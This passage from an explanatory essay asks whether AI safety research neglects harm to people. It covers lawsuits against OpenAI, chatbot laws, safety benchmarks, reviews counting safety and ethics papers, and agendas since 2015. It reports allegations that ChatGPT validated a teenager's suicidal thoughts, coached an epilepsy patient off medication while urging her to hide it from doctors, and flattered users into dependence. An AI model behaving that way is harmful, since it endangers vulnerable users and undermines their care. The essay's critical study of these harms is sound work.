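More than 170 clinicians helped with the research by writing ideal answers, rating replies or advising. They judged that the new model gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations. Since OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, a failure rate of 9 percent on them does not mean that ChatGPT fails 9 percent of suicidal users. But OpenAI also wrote the guidelines, trained the model to follow them and marked the results. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to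 77 percent of the time about whether an answer was desirable. None of these tests measured whether a reply that meets the guidelines leaves the person better off the next day.

### What the courts have and have not found

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that year. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts". OpenAI denies responsibility. It argues that, to the extent that anything can be called the cause, the harm resulted at least partly from Raine's own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. A court may therefore have to decide whether a distressed teenager's conversations were misuse or ordinary use.

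Similar suits followed. In January 2026 a judge in San Francisco ordered the coordination of 13 of them, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes Raine's case. Lawyers for some of the plaintiffs explain in Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* that the cases concern GPT-4o and raise common questions of law and fact. Coordination spares the parties from arguing the same points in several counties, but it doesn't decide who is right. A federal judge also left that question open in April when refusing to pause a separate suit over two deaths while the state cases went on, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In the stalking case, the judge ordered only that the man's account stay locked until a hearing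 in May.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, announced separate but closely coordinated cases against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not eight independent assessments of the evidence. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more private suits, one over the death of a fifteen-year-old.

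Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) reports that Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November for at least $2 billion. The state accuses OpenAI of having "deliberately engineered" ChatGPT to hook people, partly through sycophantic answers. In its account of April 2025, OpenAI describes sycophancy as something it had failed to notice. The evidence on whether the sycophancy was deliberate may differ between model versions. OpenAI published its own analysis of the problem in May 2025, which makes it harder to plead ignorance for anything after that. The Oregon complaint also cites a test by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, in which ChatGPT for Teens offered no source of help in a quarter of more than 200 cases that called for a crisis response. This evidence comes from outside OpenAI, but a court has yet to examine it.

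The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, are suing OpenAI over her death. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule that took her off her medication in about 25 days and urged her to hide the plan from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports their most unusual argument, which rests on OpenAI's published rules for its models. Users could not override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on regulated medical advice had lower authority. The parents infer that OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit and chose not to build one for medical advice. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and pointed out that it had since discontinued the model, which it withdrew from the consumer app on 13 February 2026. However, a firm rule might stop a model from telling a patient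 that her plan was dangerous.

OpenAI also has a more general defence. In October 2026, it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports its argument that ChatGPT is not a product and so cannot be a defective one. The shooting victims were third parties, but if a court accepted this argument, injured users could not rely on product liability law either and would probably have to prove that OpenAI had been careless.

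Moffatt's case is the only one of these in which a company has been found liable, and it concerned an airline fare. The rulings in the ChatGPT cases are about procedure or temporary protection. The complaints quote real conversations at length, some of them appalling, but the plaintiffs chose the quotations and OpenAI has not yet had to answer them at trial.

Regulators have begun to act before courts reach verdicts. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, especially for children. The agency used its power to study an industry, which does not require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law, so the inquiry does not establish that any of the companies did so.

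New York and California have also passed laws on companion chatbots, which took effect in November 2025 and January 2026 respectively. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human. California requires a similar reminder, with a suggestion to take a break, for users the operator knows are minors. The widower might see such a reminder, but nobody in the study by Fang and colleagues would have, because even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day.

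### Who does the work

Much of the work on these harms happens outside the institutions that write research agendas. Companies' product-safety teams have the most information, because they can see the conversations, and they can change the model within days. But they work for businesses that want people to keep using the product. Clinicians can recognize a manic episode and know what tends to help. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that in September 2025 OpenAI was drawing on more than 90 physicians in 30 countries and had begun to send some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a model that followed its guidelines more consistently. Regulators and courts can force a company to disclose records, usually after somebody has been hurt.

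Benchmark makers try to give everyone a common measure of safety. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, published a trial version of a safety benchmark, which Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) describe in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*. They set out 13 categories of hazard, meaning a source of possible harm, and wrote 43,090 test prompts for seven of them. They imagined typical, malicious and vulnerable adult users chatting in English with a general assistant. Separating these types of user helps with the man who claims to be writing a novel, because a tester can ask how a model should treat him if he is vulnerable as well as if he is malicious.

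The full version, which MLCommons released in December 2024 under the name AILuminate, has twelve categories in three groups:

| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| **Physical** | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm |
| **Non-physical** | Non-violent crimes, defamation, hate, breaches of privacy, breaches of intellectual property |
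| **Contextual** | Sexual content, specialised advice (for example on health, law or money) |

The benchmark sorts hazards by the content of an answer, not by who gets hurt. Suicide and specialised advice mainly endanger the user, while most of the crimes endanger someone else. Weapons that could kill thousands of people are in the same group as self-harm, so covering extreme risks evidently did not require leaving out consumer protection. But sycophancy and emotional dependence have no category of their own. Because the tests use single prompts, they would probably miss dependence that builds up over months of individually harmless replies.

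A harm's absence from a research agenda is therefore weak evidence that it is being neglected. Correcting an airline's refund rules, for example, doesn't require a research programme. In April 2025 OpenAI had research on emotional reliance but had not connected it to the decision to launch. Another published list of problems would hardly have changed that, but a test that could stop the launch might have.

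Other parts of the problem do need research. It is much easier to reward a model for pleasing someone today than for leaving her better off in six months, and a company has limited reason to pay for studies that might show its most devoted customers should use its product less. An agenda for AI safety as a whole could fairly be charged with neglect for leaving this out, but the stated scope of the 2016 agenda was only accidents. That agenda also included scalable oversight, the problem of objectives that people cannot check often enough, which describes the difficulty rather well.

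## Whether safety research neglects harm to people

People who say AI safety research neglects harm to people may mean that safety researchers do too little work on it given the size of the harm, that no field does enough, or that safety researchers fall short of their own aims. One of these claims could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

To show that hospital software like the program that passed over Black patients gets too little research for the harm it does, a critic would need to know how many patients it harms, how badly, and how this compares with other problems. The critic would also need some idea of what more research could achieve. Ten papers may be plenty for a harm that affects millions if a manufacturer can correct the fault within weeks, while a hundred may be too few for a rarer harm that nobody knows how to prevent. Paper counts measure only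 research effort, and only roughly, since one paper may take a student a month and another may take forty people a year.

A critic who wants to show that nobody does enough about harm to people would have to look at ethics conferences, medical journals, companies and regulators as well as safety research. If other researchers study hospital software thoroughly, patients lose little when safety researchers ignore it. But each field may also leave a problem to the other, and the critic would only discover this by counting the work in both.

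To show that safety researchers fail by their own standards, a critic would compare their stated aims with what they publish. Counts of papers are best suited to this test, but the critic has to choose whose aims to use. The 2016 agenda excluded fairness, for instance, but an organisation that claims to protect all of humanity has committed itself to a broader aim.

Three large reviews have counted published papers, but none measured harm, so they cannot show whether there is too little research relative to the amount of harm. They are more useful for the other two questions.

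### What safety papers are about

Silva and Oduro collected 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four machine learning conferences supplied 76.5 percent of the papers, three language processing conferences 21.1 percent, and three ethics conferences 2.5 percent. A language model sorted each paper by title and abstract into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. A closely related model then rechecked the 8,374 papers in the ethics and safety classes and removed those that addressed their class's topic only in passing. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

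Safety papers increased from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). Ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 percent of the total, but their number rose from 318 to 1,213 because the conferences grew so fast. These counts don't show whether one field grew at the other's expense.

The second model also labeled whether each abstract mentioned harm that AI does to people or social groups, even in a single sentence. It found such a mention in 11.3 percent of safety papers and 77.8 percent of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset, and none named Black communities.

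The 11.3 percent figure shows how often authors say who might get hurt, not what share of safety research protects people. The instructions told the model not to count catastrophic risk or general references to "harmful content". If a team trains a chatbot to refuse to help people build bombs, but its abstract speaks only of harmful outputs, the paper counts as mentioning no harm to people, even though the team wants to prevent deaths. The figure is still useful because researchers who never ask who might get hurt may not notice that a safeguard fails for some groups.

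The share also varies a great deal between subjects:

| Main subject | Safety papers | Share that mention harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| **Interpretability (how models work inside)** | 761 | 2% |
| **Red-teaming** | 422 | 22% |
| **Alignment training** | 398 | 17% |
| **Adversarial robustness (resistance to attacks)** | 127 | 7% |
| **Safeguards** | 124 | 8% |
| **Scalable oversight** | 113 | 5% |
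| **Evaluations of harm and trustworthiness** | 91 | 26% |
| **Auditing and outside evaluation** | 13 | 46% |

Interpretability accounts for more than a third of all safety papers. Without it, the share would be about 16 percent. Much interpretability research is remote from its uses, so it doesn't have to mention the people it might affect in every abstract. The 26 percent for evaluations of harm and trustworthiness is harder to excuse, because Silva and Oduro defined that subject to include biased and unfair outputs. None of the 91 papers on that subject made race a substantial topic.

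Safety researchers also rarely gather evidence from people. Almost 94 percent of their papers relied on automated metrics, about 1 percent studied people, and 0.8 percent used evidence from deployed systems. Research based on automated metrics could hardly show how doctors respond to an algorithm's advice, or how months of conversation with a chatbot affect a lonely user. Ethics researchers used these other kinds of evidence more often, but only about a tenth of their papers studied people, and under 5 percent drew on deployed systems.

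Few of these papers address extreme risks either. Silva and Oduro found 14 papers on scheming and deception, 11 that tested models for dangerous capabilities, two on control (restraining a model that may be working against its developers), and one on biological risks. Together these 28 papers make up 1.3 percent of safety research. This may be the more embarrassing result, because the field's best-known argument is that AI might cause a catastrophe.

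The count probably understates the work, however. Silva and Oduro counted each paper under one main subject, so a paper on detecting signs of lying inside a model may be among the 761 on interpretability. Companies and independent laboratories also publish much of their work outside conferences. But even if the true number were several times higher, most safety papers at these conferences would still be mainly about how models work and misbehave, not about a catastrophe or a particular group of victims.

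### How much the sorting rules decide

Silva and Oduro instructed the models to classify work on social bias in language models as ethics, unless a paper treated the bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. A typical study of racial bias in a chatbot would therefore have been excluded when they counted how many safety papers mention race. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their result is "partly true by construction". They chose the narrow definition because it matches the one in companies' frontier safety frameworks, and they wanted to see what it leaves out.

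To address this problem, they offer three measures that they say do not depend on the labels. But one of these, how often safety papers mention race at all, does depend on them, because the rule moved the papers most likely to discuss race from safety to ethics.

The other two measures are better because they cover all 254 papers, in either class, that made race a substantial or central topic. Only three of these papers described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, whether or not they also used that of ethics. Several of the others reported that safety's own tools (toxicity filters, hate-speech detectors and alignment training) harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English, but presented this as a problem of ethics.

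The last measure is where the papers appeared. The three ethics conferences published 139 of the 254. The four machine learning conferences supplied three-quarters of the whole collection but published only 30 of these papers, which supports the claim that work on racial harm remains marginal in machine learning. However, the language-processing conferences published 85, a third of these papers from about a fifth of the collection, so a substantial share of this work appears outside the ethics conferences.

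The vocabulary result is the hardest to dismiss, but it shows how researchers describe their work, not whether they study harm to people. If a faulty filter blocks someone's messages, she is no worse off because the paper about it uses the word "fairness", but she is if the people who build filters never read it.

Silva and Oduro also gave the models only titles and abstracts, so their counts show what authors chose to emphasise. If a team tested a safeguard on several dialects but reported the results only in the body of the paper, Silva and Oduro would have missed those results.

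To check the labels, they had a model from another company label samples of the papers again and calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after correcting for chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.91 for whether a paper named Black communities and 0.70 for whether it mentioned harm to people, but only 0.46 for whether ethics or safety was more than a side note. The two models agreed on that last question for 85 percent of papers, but because most papers passed, chance alone would have produced much of that agreement.

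Silva and Oduro reply that kappa understates agreement when one answer is much more common than the other. A measure less sensitive to this gave 0.79. One of them also reviewed the 34 papers in the samples on which the models disagreed about this point and sided with the original model on 29, though this was not an independent check. Still, errors of this kind would mostly change which papers belong in the total of 2,182, and they seem unlikely to explain the gap between 11 and 78 percent.

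The choice of definition matters far more. Roytburg and Miller, whose definition of safety includes robustness and all work on explaining models, had classified papers from many of the same conferences. Silva and Oduro found 4,317 papers that appeared in both collections and compared the labels. The columns show how their own screening model had classified the papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety or ethics:

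| | Ethics | Safety | Reliability and explanation | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety** | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| **2,091 papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics** | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |

The two studies largely agree on what counts as ethics, but Silva and Oduro accept little more than a quarter of the papers that Roytburg and Miller classify as safety. For example, a method that helps an image classifier handle blurred photographs would be safety research under Roytburg and Miller's broad definition but reliability research under Silva and Oduro's narrower one.

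Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, also searched broadly. They looked in two academic databases for papers on AI with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and found more by following references from 11 influential papers. The search ended in November 2023. After reading the results, they kept 383 papers and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples or corrupted images. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI systems, and included the papers on existential risk. They concluded that safety research covers far more than human extinction, and that it continues the work of older disciplines such as aviation safety.

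Part of this result is unsurprising given the search terms. "Robust" is a standard word in statistics for methods that tolerate bad data, so a search for it will find many papers about bad data.

The review also does little to rebut the charge that safety research neglects people. It shows that safety researchers work on ordinary failures, but not that they pay much attention to the people those failures hurt. A method that tolerates corrupted images might help a patient whose scan is blurred, but it might not help anyone in particular. The review's eight types of risk do not include discrimination. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out papers whose lessons applied only to one narrow use of AI, which could have excluded a study of a single hospital's software.

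### Whether the two communities work apart

If safety and ethics researchers rarely meet, problems that involve both fields may get too little attention from either. Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate the two groups are. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 216 keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers. They labelled a paper "pure" safety or ethics if all its keywords came from one field's list, and "mixed" if they came from both. They labelled authors similarly, based on all of each author's papers.

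Their best-known result is that 83.1 percent of collaborations took place within one community. They describe these as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". But in one of their own tables, 51.0 percent of the 4,564 authors in the network were mixed, 27.0 percent were pure safety authors and 22.0 percent were pure ethics authors. The network includes only authors with at least two papers.

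Roytburg and Miller don't explain what happened to the mixed authors, but their other percentages give a clue. They report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' collaborations were with other ethics researchers. Suppose that out of 591 collaborations, 277 join two safety authors, 214 join two ethics authors, and 100 join one of each. Then 277 of the safety authors' 377 collaborations are with each other (73.5 percent), as are 214 of the ethics authors' 314 (68.2 percent). Altogether, 491 of the 591 collaborations, or 83.1 percent, are within one community.

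The three figures fit exactly, leaving no room for mixed authors as a separate group. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have either left the mixed authors out of the calculation or assigned each one to a side. If they left them out, the result excludes half the researchers in the network, and the half most likely to connect the communities. If they assigned them to sides, many of the authors they call exclusively focused on one subject had published on both.

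The 51 percent figure may exaggerate the overlap. The safety keywords included "testing", "validation" and "explainability", so a paper on fair hiring that mentioned validation could count as mixed. Authors with many papers also have more chances to be counted as mixed. Only 9.5 percent of papers were mixed. The communities are probably separate to some degree, but the 83.1 percent figure is a poor measure of how separate they are.

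Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between the communities are fragile. Their abstract says that 5 percent of papers are responsible for more than 85 percent of the connections, but the detailed results are about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, and the top 1 percent lie on 58.0 percent. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, these figures were still 86.4 and 52.9 percent. Most of the concentration therefore has little to do with safety and ethics, and arises because a few prolific people connect the network, whatever they work on.

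Their evidence on distance is somewhat better. Chains of five or fewer co-authorships connected 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when the researchers were labelled at random. Such chains connected 23.6 percent of pairs of safety researchers but 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly farther from one another than from safety researchers, so ethics looks more like a loose collection of groups than a single closed group.

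Co-authorship is an indirect measure, because people can read each other's work without writing papers together. In their larger study of 3,555 papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model read the full texts and score how seriously each paper engaged with the other field. It classed 95.4 percent as disengaged. Three-quarters of ethics papers and 60 percent of safety papers never referred to the other field.

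Most papers on a narrow technical problem have no particular reason to discuss a neighbouring field, so "disengaged" need not mean a deliberate refusal. The omission matters more when a solution in one field creates a problem in the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language had biased models against marginalised groups. They recommend systematic research on how the two fields' safeguards interact and who is harmed when they conflict. The separation could most plausibly hurt people if a safety team installed a filter without knowing that ethics researchers had already shown whose speech it misclassifies.

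### Who else does the work

Researchers have published many papers on discrimination. If "neglect" means too little work by anyone, fairness as a general subject is a poor example of it. Silva and Oduro counted 1,778 ethics papers on fairness and 976 on privacy and surveillance. *Whose fairness?* (2026) covers 692 papers on bias in AI, and the yearly number rose from 53 in 2021 to 145 in 2023 and 156 in 2025.

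Ethics researchers, too, write far more about methods than about particular systems and the people they affect. Nearly half of the 692 papers offered general methods or frameworks for reducing bias, while 115 dealt with health. Silva and Oduro found only 67 papers in six years whose main subject was an audit of an algorithm for bias or similar faults, the kind of study that exposed the errors in face analysis. That is 1.6 percent of ethics research, hardly more than the share of safety research that deals with extreme risks. They also found just 77 papers that named Black communities, though the true number is higher because the model missed abstracts that only implied them, for instance by mentioning dark-skinned patients.

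The counts are even less informative about harm to people who use AI products. Silva and Oduro divided ethics and safety into 39 subjects, none of them devoted to sycophancy or emotional dependence. In their later study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed emotional over-reliance among the risks that ethics researchers address and sycophancy among those that safety researchers do. A chatbot that flatters a lonely man until he depends on it combines both risks, and neither field is clearly responsible for addressing the harm to him.

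Companies' own research might fill this gap, but all three reviews leave out most of it. Silva and Oduro, like Roytburg and Miller, examined conference proceedings, which exclude company reports, most preprints and posts on forums such as LessWrong. *AI Safety for Everyone* has nearly the same omissions, though it includes some influential preprints. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) does count papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but only those relevant to large-scale accidents and misuse. It also omits work that the companies kept private or shared in other forms.

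*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) bears more directly on users. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and classified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' dealt with high-stakes topics such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or false answers. The companies had also lost interest in bias and left it largely to universities. Strauss and colleagues attribute these gaps partly to commercial incentives and to outsiders' lack of data on how people use the products.

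These are the most direct figures on whether anyone studies harm to users, but they have serious limits. Strauss and colleagues found the high-stakes papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. Their data end a month before the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, so they also predate the lawsuits and OpenAI's later work on distressed users. They also excluded system cards, the documents in which companies describe their tests of new models. Companies may therefore study these harms considerably more than the 4 percent figure implies. A company that studies its users without publishing may protect them well, but outsiders can't check its results or use them to protect other companies' customers.

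## How research agendas have been revised since 2015

Lists of problems in AI safety appeared both before and after the 2016 agenda on accidents. Later researchers, governments and companies redrew the boundaries of the subject. Some revisions widened it to include more kinds of harm, and some narrowed it. Others divided the work, leaving out a harm on the assumption that another field or team would deal with it. Dividing the work can look the same on paper as narrowing the subject, and the difference is whether anyone takes up the omitted harm.

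*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) was partly meant to give ideas to grant applicants. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) covered only research that might help prevent human extinction. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised the 2016 agenda with the help of two of the people who wrote it. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), by a team at DeepMind, listed the harms that language models were causing or might soon cause. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), by much of the same team, extended the list and examined how to test for each harm.

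Two conferences in Singapore produced the broadest international agendas, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev.

| Authors and year | Main categories | Discrimination | Harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Future of Life Institute, 2015** | Economics, law and ethics, robust computer science; a separate long-term list | Partly inside, as economic inequality by race, class and gender | Partly inside, through privacy and liability |
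| **Amodei and colleagues, 2016** | Five problems behind accidents | Outside, as a related subject | Inside if accidental |
| **Critch and Krueger, 2020** | 29 research directions, grouped by how many people and AI systems they involve | Outside | Outside |
| **Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021** | Robustness, monitoring, alignment, systemic safety | Outside, as a related subject | Partly inside, for example through addictive platforms |
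| **Weidinger and colleagues, 2021** | Six areas of harm from language models | Inside, and first on the list | Inside |
| **Weidinger and colleagues, 2023** | Six areas of harm, tested at three levels | Inside | Inside |
| **Singapore Consensus, 2025** | Risk assessment, development, control | No section of its own | Partly inside, through effects on privacy and misinformation |
| **Singapore Consensus, 2026** | The same three, plus societal resilience | No section of its own | Inside, with its own policy area |

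### From law and economics to computer science

The short-term half of the 2015 survey covers several academic fields. It begins with economics, asking which jobs machines will take first and whether growing gaps in income will fall along lines of race, class and gender. It then turns to law and ethics, with questions about autonomous weapons, privacy, the duties of computer scientists and liability. The survey remarks that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads, their makers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes.

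The survey turns to computer science only after the economic and legal questions, and divides it under four headings. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validity means checking that the specification was the right one. Security keeps intruders from manipulating the system, and control lets people correct it once it is running. The long-term list uses the same four headings but leaves out the economic and legal questions, although separate chapters deal with forecasting and policy.

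By January 2017, technical headings dominated. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), which Richard Mallah wrote for a conference, opens with a diagram of the field. The diagram has a heading for theoretical foundations and four others that closely match the technical headings of 2015. Economics and law have no heading, and ethics remains mainly as the engineering problem of how to give a machine values.

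Mallah says he borrowed heavily from the 2015 survey, the 2016 agenda and two technical agendas from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found. Three of these four sources were technical, so the result is unsurprising. It is unclear from the diagram whether anyone decided that lawyers and economists should work elsewhere, or Mallah simply chose topics that suited the conference.

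### Extinction, rare events and growing capabilities

Critch and Krueger complained in 2020 that they knew of no technical agenda that discussed existential risk explicitly and at length. They suggested several reasons, among them that science fiction had made the subject look unserious and that computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their work might do. They also pointed out that most research relevant to extinction helps with smaller problems too, so people tend to explain it through those, which are more concrete. They cited the 2016 agenda as an example.

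"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (2020) focuses on extinction rather than catastrophes in general because extinction is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. The paper reviews 29 existing research directions, such as making models' decisions explainable and finding ways for several people to share control of one system, and discusses how research in each direction might itself do harm.

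Fairness falls outside their subject, but they did consider where it belongs. They write that most unfair or unaccountable systems do not directly threaten anyone's body or property, so people often don't count them as safety problems. If AI came to have far more influence over the world, however, ethical failures in governing it could threaten people's survival, much as a badly governed state can endanger the public now. On this view, a biased lending model is worth studying partly as practice for governing more powerful AI. That is a reason to fund some research on fairness, but it would favour research whose lessons apply to advanced AI, whether or not that research helped the customers banks are turning away.

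Critch and Krueger add that leaving out other social issues is "in no way intended as an appraisal of their importance". There is little reason to doubt them, but the disclaimer doesn't show whether anyone else is working on those issues. Similar disclaimers have become common. Amodei and colleagues in 2016 and Hendrycks and colleagues in 2021 both declared strong support for work on fairness and privacy, but left these subjects out for reasons of scope.

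The 2021 agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues added security and abuse, which the 2016 agenda had excluded. It includes monitoring for malicious use, detecting triggers that an attacker has hidden in a model, and using machine learning to defend computer networks. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute much of this change to the new abilities of recent models. GPT-3, for instance, had learned some arithmetic as it grew, without being explicitly trained in it. Nobody can be sure that a model is safe to release without knowing what it can do, so they proposed that large research groups scan their models for dangerous abilities.

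They chose to concentrate on problems where greater capability makes systems less safe, or that are likely to get harder within the decade. They also emphasised long-tail risks, which are rare events with very large effects. One of their examples is the 2010 stock market crash, when automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars of value in minutes.

Cyberattacks clearly satisfy this rule. No explanation was given for why fairness fails it, and the reason isn't obvious. A more capable speech recogniser may understand more accents, which would reduce discrimination. But organisations also hand more decisions to more capable systems, so any remaining error may affect more people.

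The 2021 agenda contains more about users than its stated scope suggests. In a passage on misspecified objectives, Hendrycks and colleagues describe platforms that maximised clicks as a stand-in for enjoyment and ended up addicting many of their users. They wanted researchers to design recommendation systems around people's wellbeing instead of their engagement, but noted that what feels good now often conflicts with what is good for a person later. They also raised the prospect that many people would spend most of their time talking to "compelling bots" and little with other humans. The agenda was published more than a year before ChatGPT and almost four years before the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. Although this widely available agenda had described a closely related problem, OpenAI still had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025.

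### DeepMind's list of harms

DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy has almost the opposite scope. Weidinger and colleagues divided 21 risks into six areas: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private or sensitive information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from conversing with a humanlike system, and effects on jobs, access and the environment. They marked each risk as observed or anticipated and illustrated it with an invented example.

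"Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models" (2021) lists four risks under discrimination. A model can repeat stereotypes, treat some people as abnormal (for example, by assuming that every family consists of a father, a mother and a child), produce abusive language, or work less well for some groups than for others. Under conversation, the paper covers people who overestimate a humanlike chatbot and use it unsafely, and people who trust it enough to reveal information that others could exploit. It classes bad medical and legal advice as misinformation.

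One team excluded superintelligence and risks that depend on capabilities several years away, and referred readers to the safety literature for these. In the same year, another team referred readers elsewhere for present harms. Together, the two documents covered present and future harms fairly well, but few researchers are likely to have used both, because papers in one field rarely refer to the other.

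The taxonomy was among the most cited lists of AI risks, and its makers had kept updating it, so *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database built from many such lists, used it as the starting point for its own categories. The repository's basic structure therefore includes discrimination and harm to users. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) similarly lists unequal social effects alongside unreliable systems and harmful goals that emerge in training.

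By 2023 the DeepMind team had widened its list to cover images, sound and video as well as text. The 2021 version had left out the working conditions of people who label training data, but the new one included underpaid labelling. Weidinger and colleagues also put emotional dependence on a model in the same table as help in making biological hazards.

"Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" (2023) proposed a change in how to test AI systems, with three levels of evaluation illustrated by misinformation. At the first level, testers check whether a model produces false statements. At the second, researchers study whether users believe them, which may depend on who the users are and how the product presents its answers. At the third, researchers look for effects on a whole society, such as a loss of trust in the news. A model that does fairly well at the first level could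 still mislead many people if it is widely used, while one that does badly might mislead few. The proposal turned the sociotechnical view that Raji and Dobbe had urged into a plan for testing.

Weidinger and colleagues then collected all the relevant tests known to them and their reviewers up to October 2023. Most examined only a model's output or data, and three-quarters examined only text. The team found four public tests for audio and none for video. They found 83 tests for unfair representation of social groups, but several considered only binary gender or skin colour, and none covered disability, age, religion, nationality or social class. The collection was probably incomplete, since it relied on what the team and reviewers knew. It still suggests that adding a harm to a taxonomy is much easier than getting somebody to build a test for it.

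They hoped the two research communities would merge. They argued that the risks each community studied were converging in timing and in the technology behind them, and that this was "forcing a collapse" of the barriers between the fields. The argument about the technology was reasonable, because the same language model can insult a minority and help a hacker. But judging by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's later study, the literature has been slow to reflect this convergence.

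### Specialised agendas

A large company can also divide the work among its teams. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a different Google DeepMind team sorted harm into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems. The team focused on misuse and misalignment, arguing that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can greatly reduce mistakes when there is no adversary, and that structural risks often need separate solutions.

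Discrimination could fit within the four categories, probably as a mistake or a structural risk, but neither was a priority. The argument about mistakes is fair for severe harm, which the team had in mind, but weaker for everyday harm. Testing only finds the mistakes that somebody thinks to test for, and the companies behind the face analysis products could have measured their error rates on darker-skinned women years before Buolamwini and Gebru did. Google DeepMind had another team working on discrimination, though, so its choice looks more like division of labour than neglect.

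Anthropic's recommended research directions, also published in 2025, concentrate on catastrophic risks from advanced systems. They include better tests of models' capabilities and goals, ways to restrain a model that may be working against its developers, and safeguards that are harder for users to get around. A smaller organisation whose only team follows this list would not cover discrimination.

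Security now has its own agenda. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders in industry, government and civil society, held a workshop, and ranked the resulting priorities by importance and by cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first for importance, followed by sharing information about incidents and setting rules on what AI agents may access. An agenda about theft and sabotage is unlikely to settle what patients are owed when a hospital uses an algorithm.

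The agenda also shows how a specialised list can reflect the specialists' interests. Several of its authors work for Irregular, the company that helped run Anthropic's misconfigured tests. Irregular sells red-teaming and security assessments, and specifications for high-quality red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose that such recommendations could expand the company's market, and they had RAND, a research organisation, arrange independent reviews. The recommendations may well be right, but patients and job applicants have no comparable industry to write an agenda for them.

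### Consumer protection in the Singapore agendas

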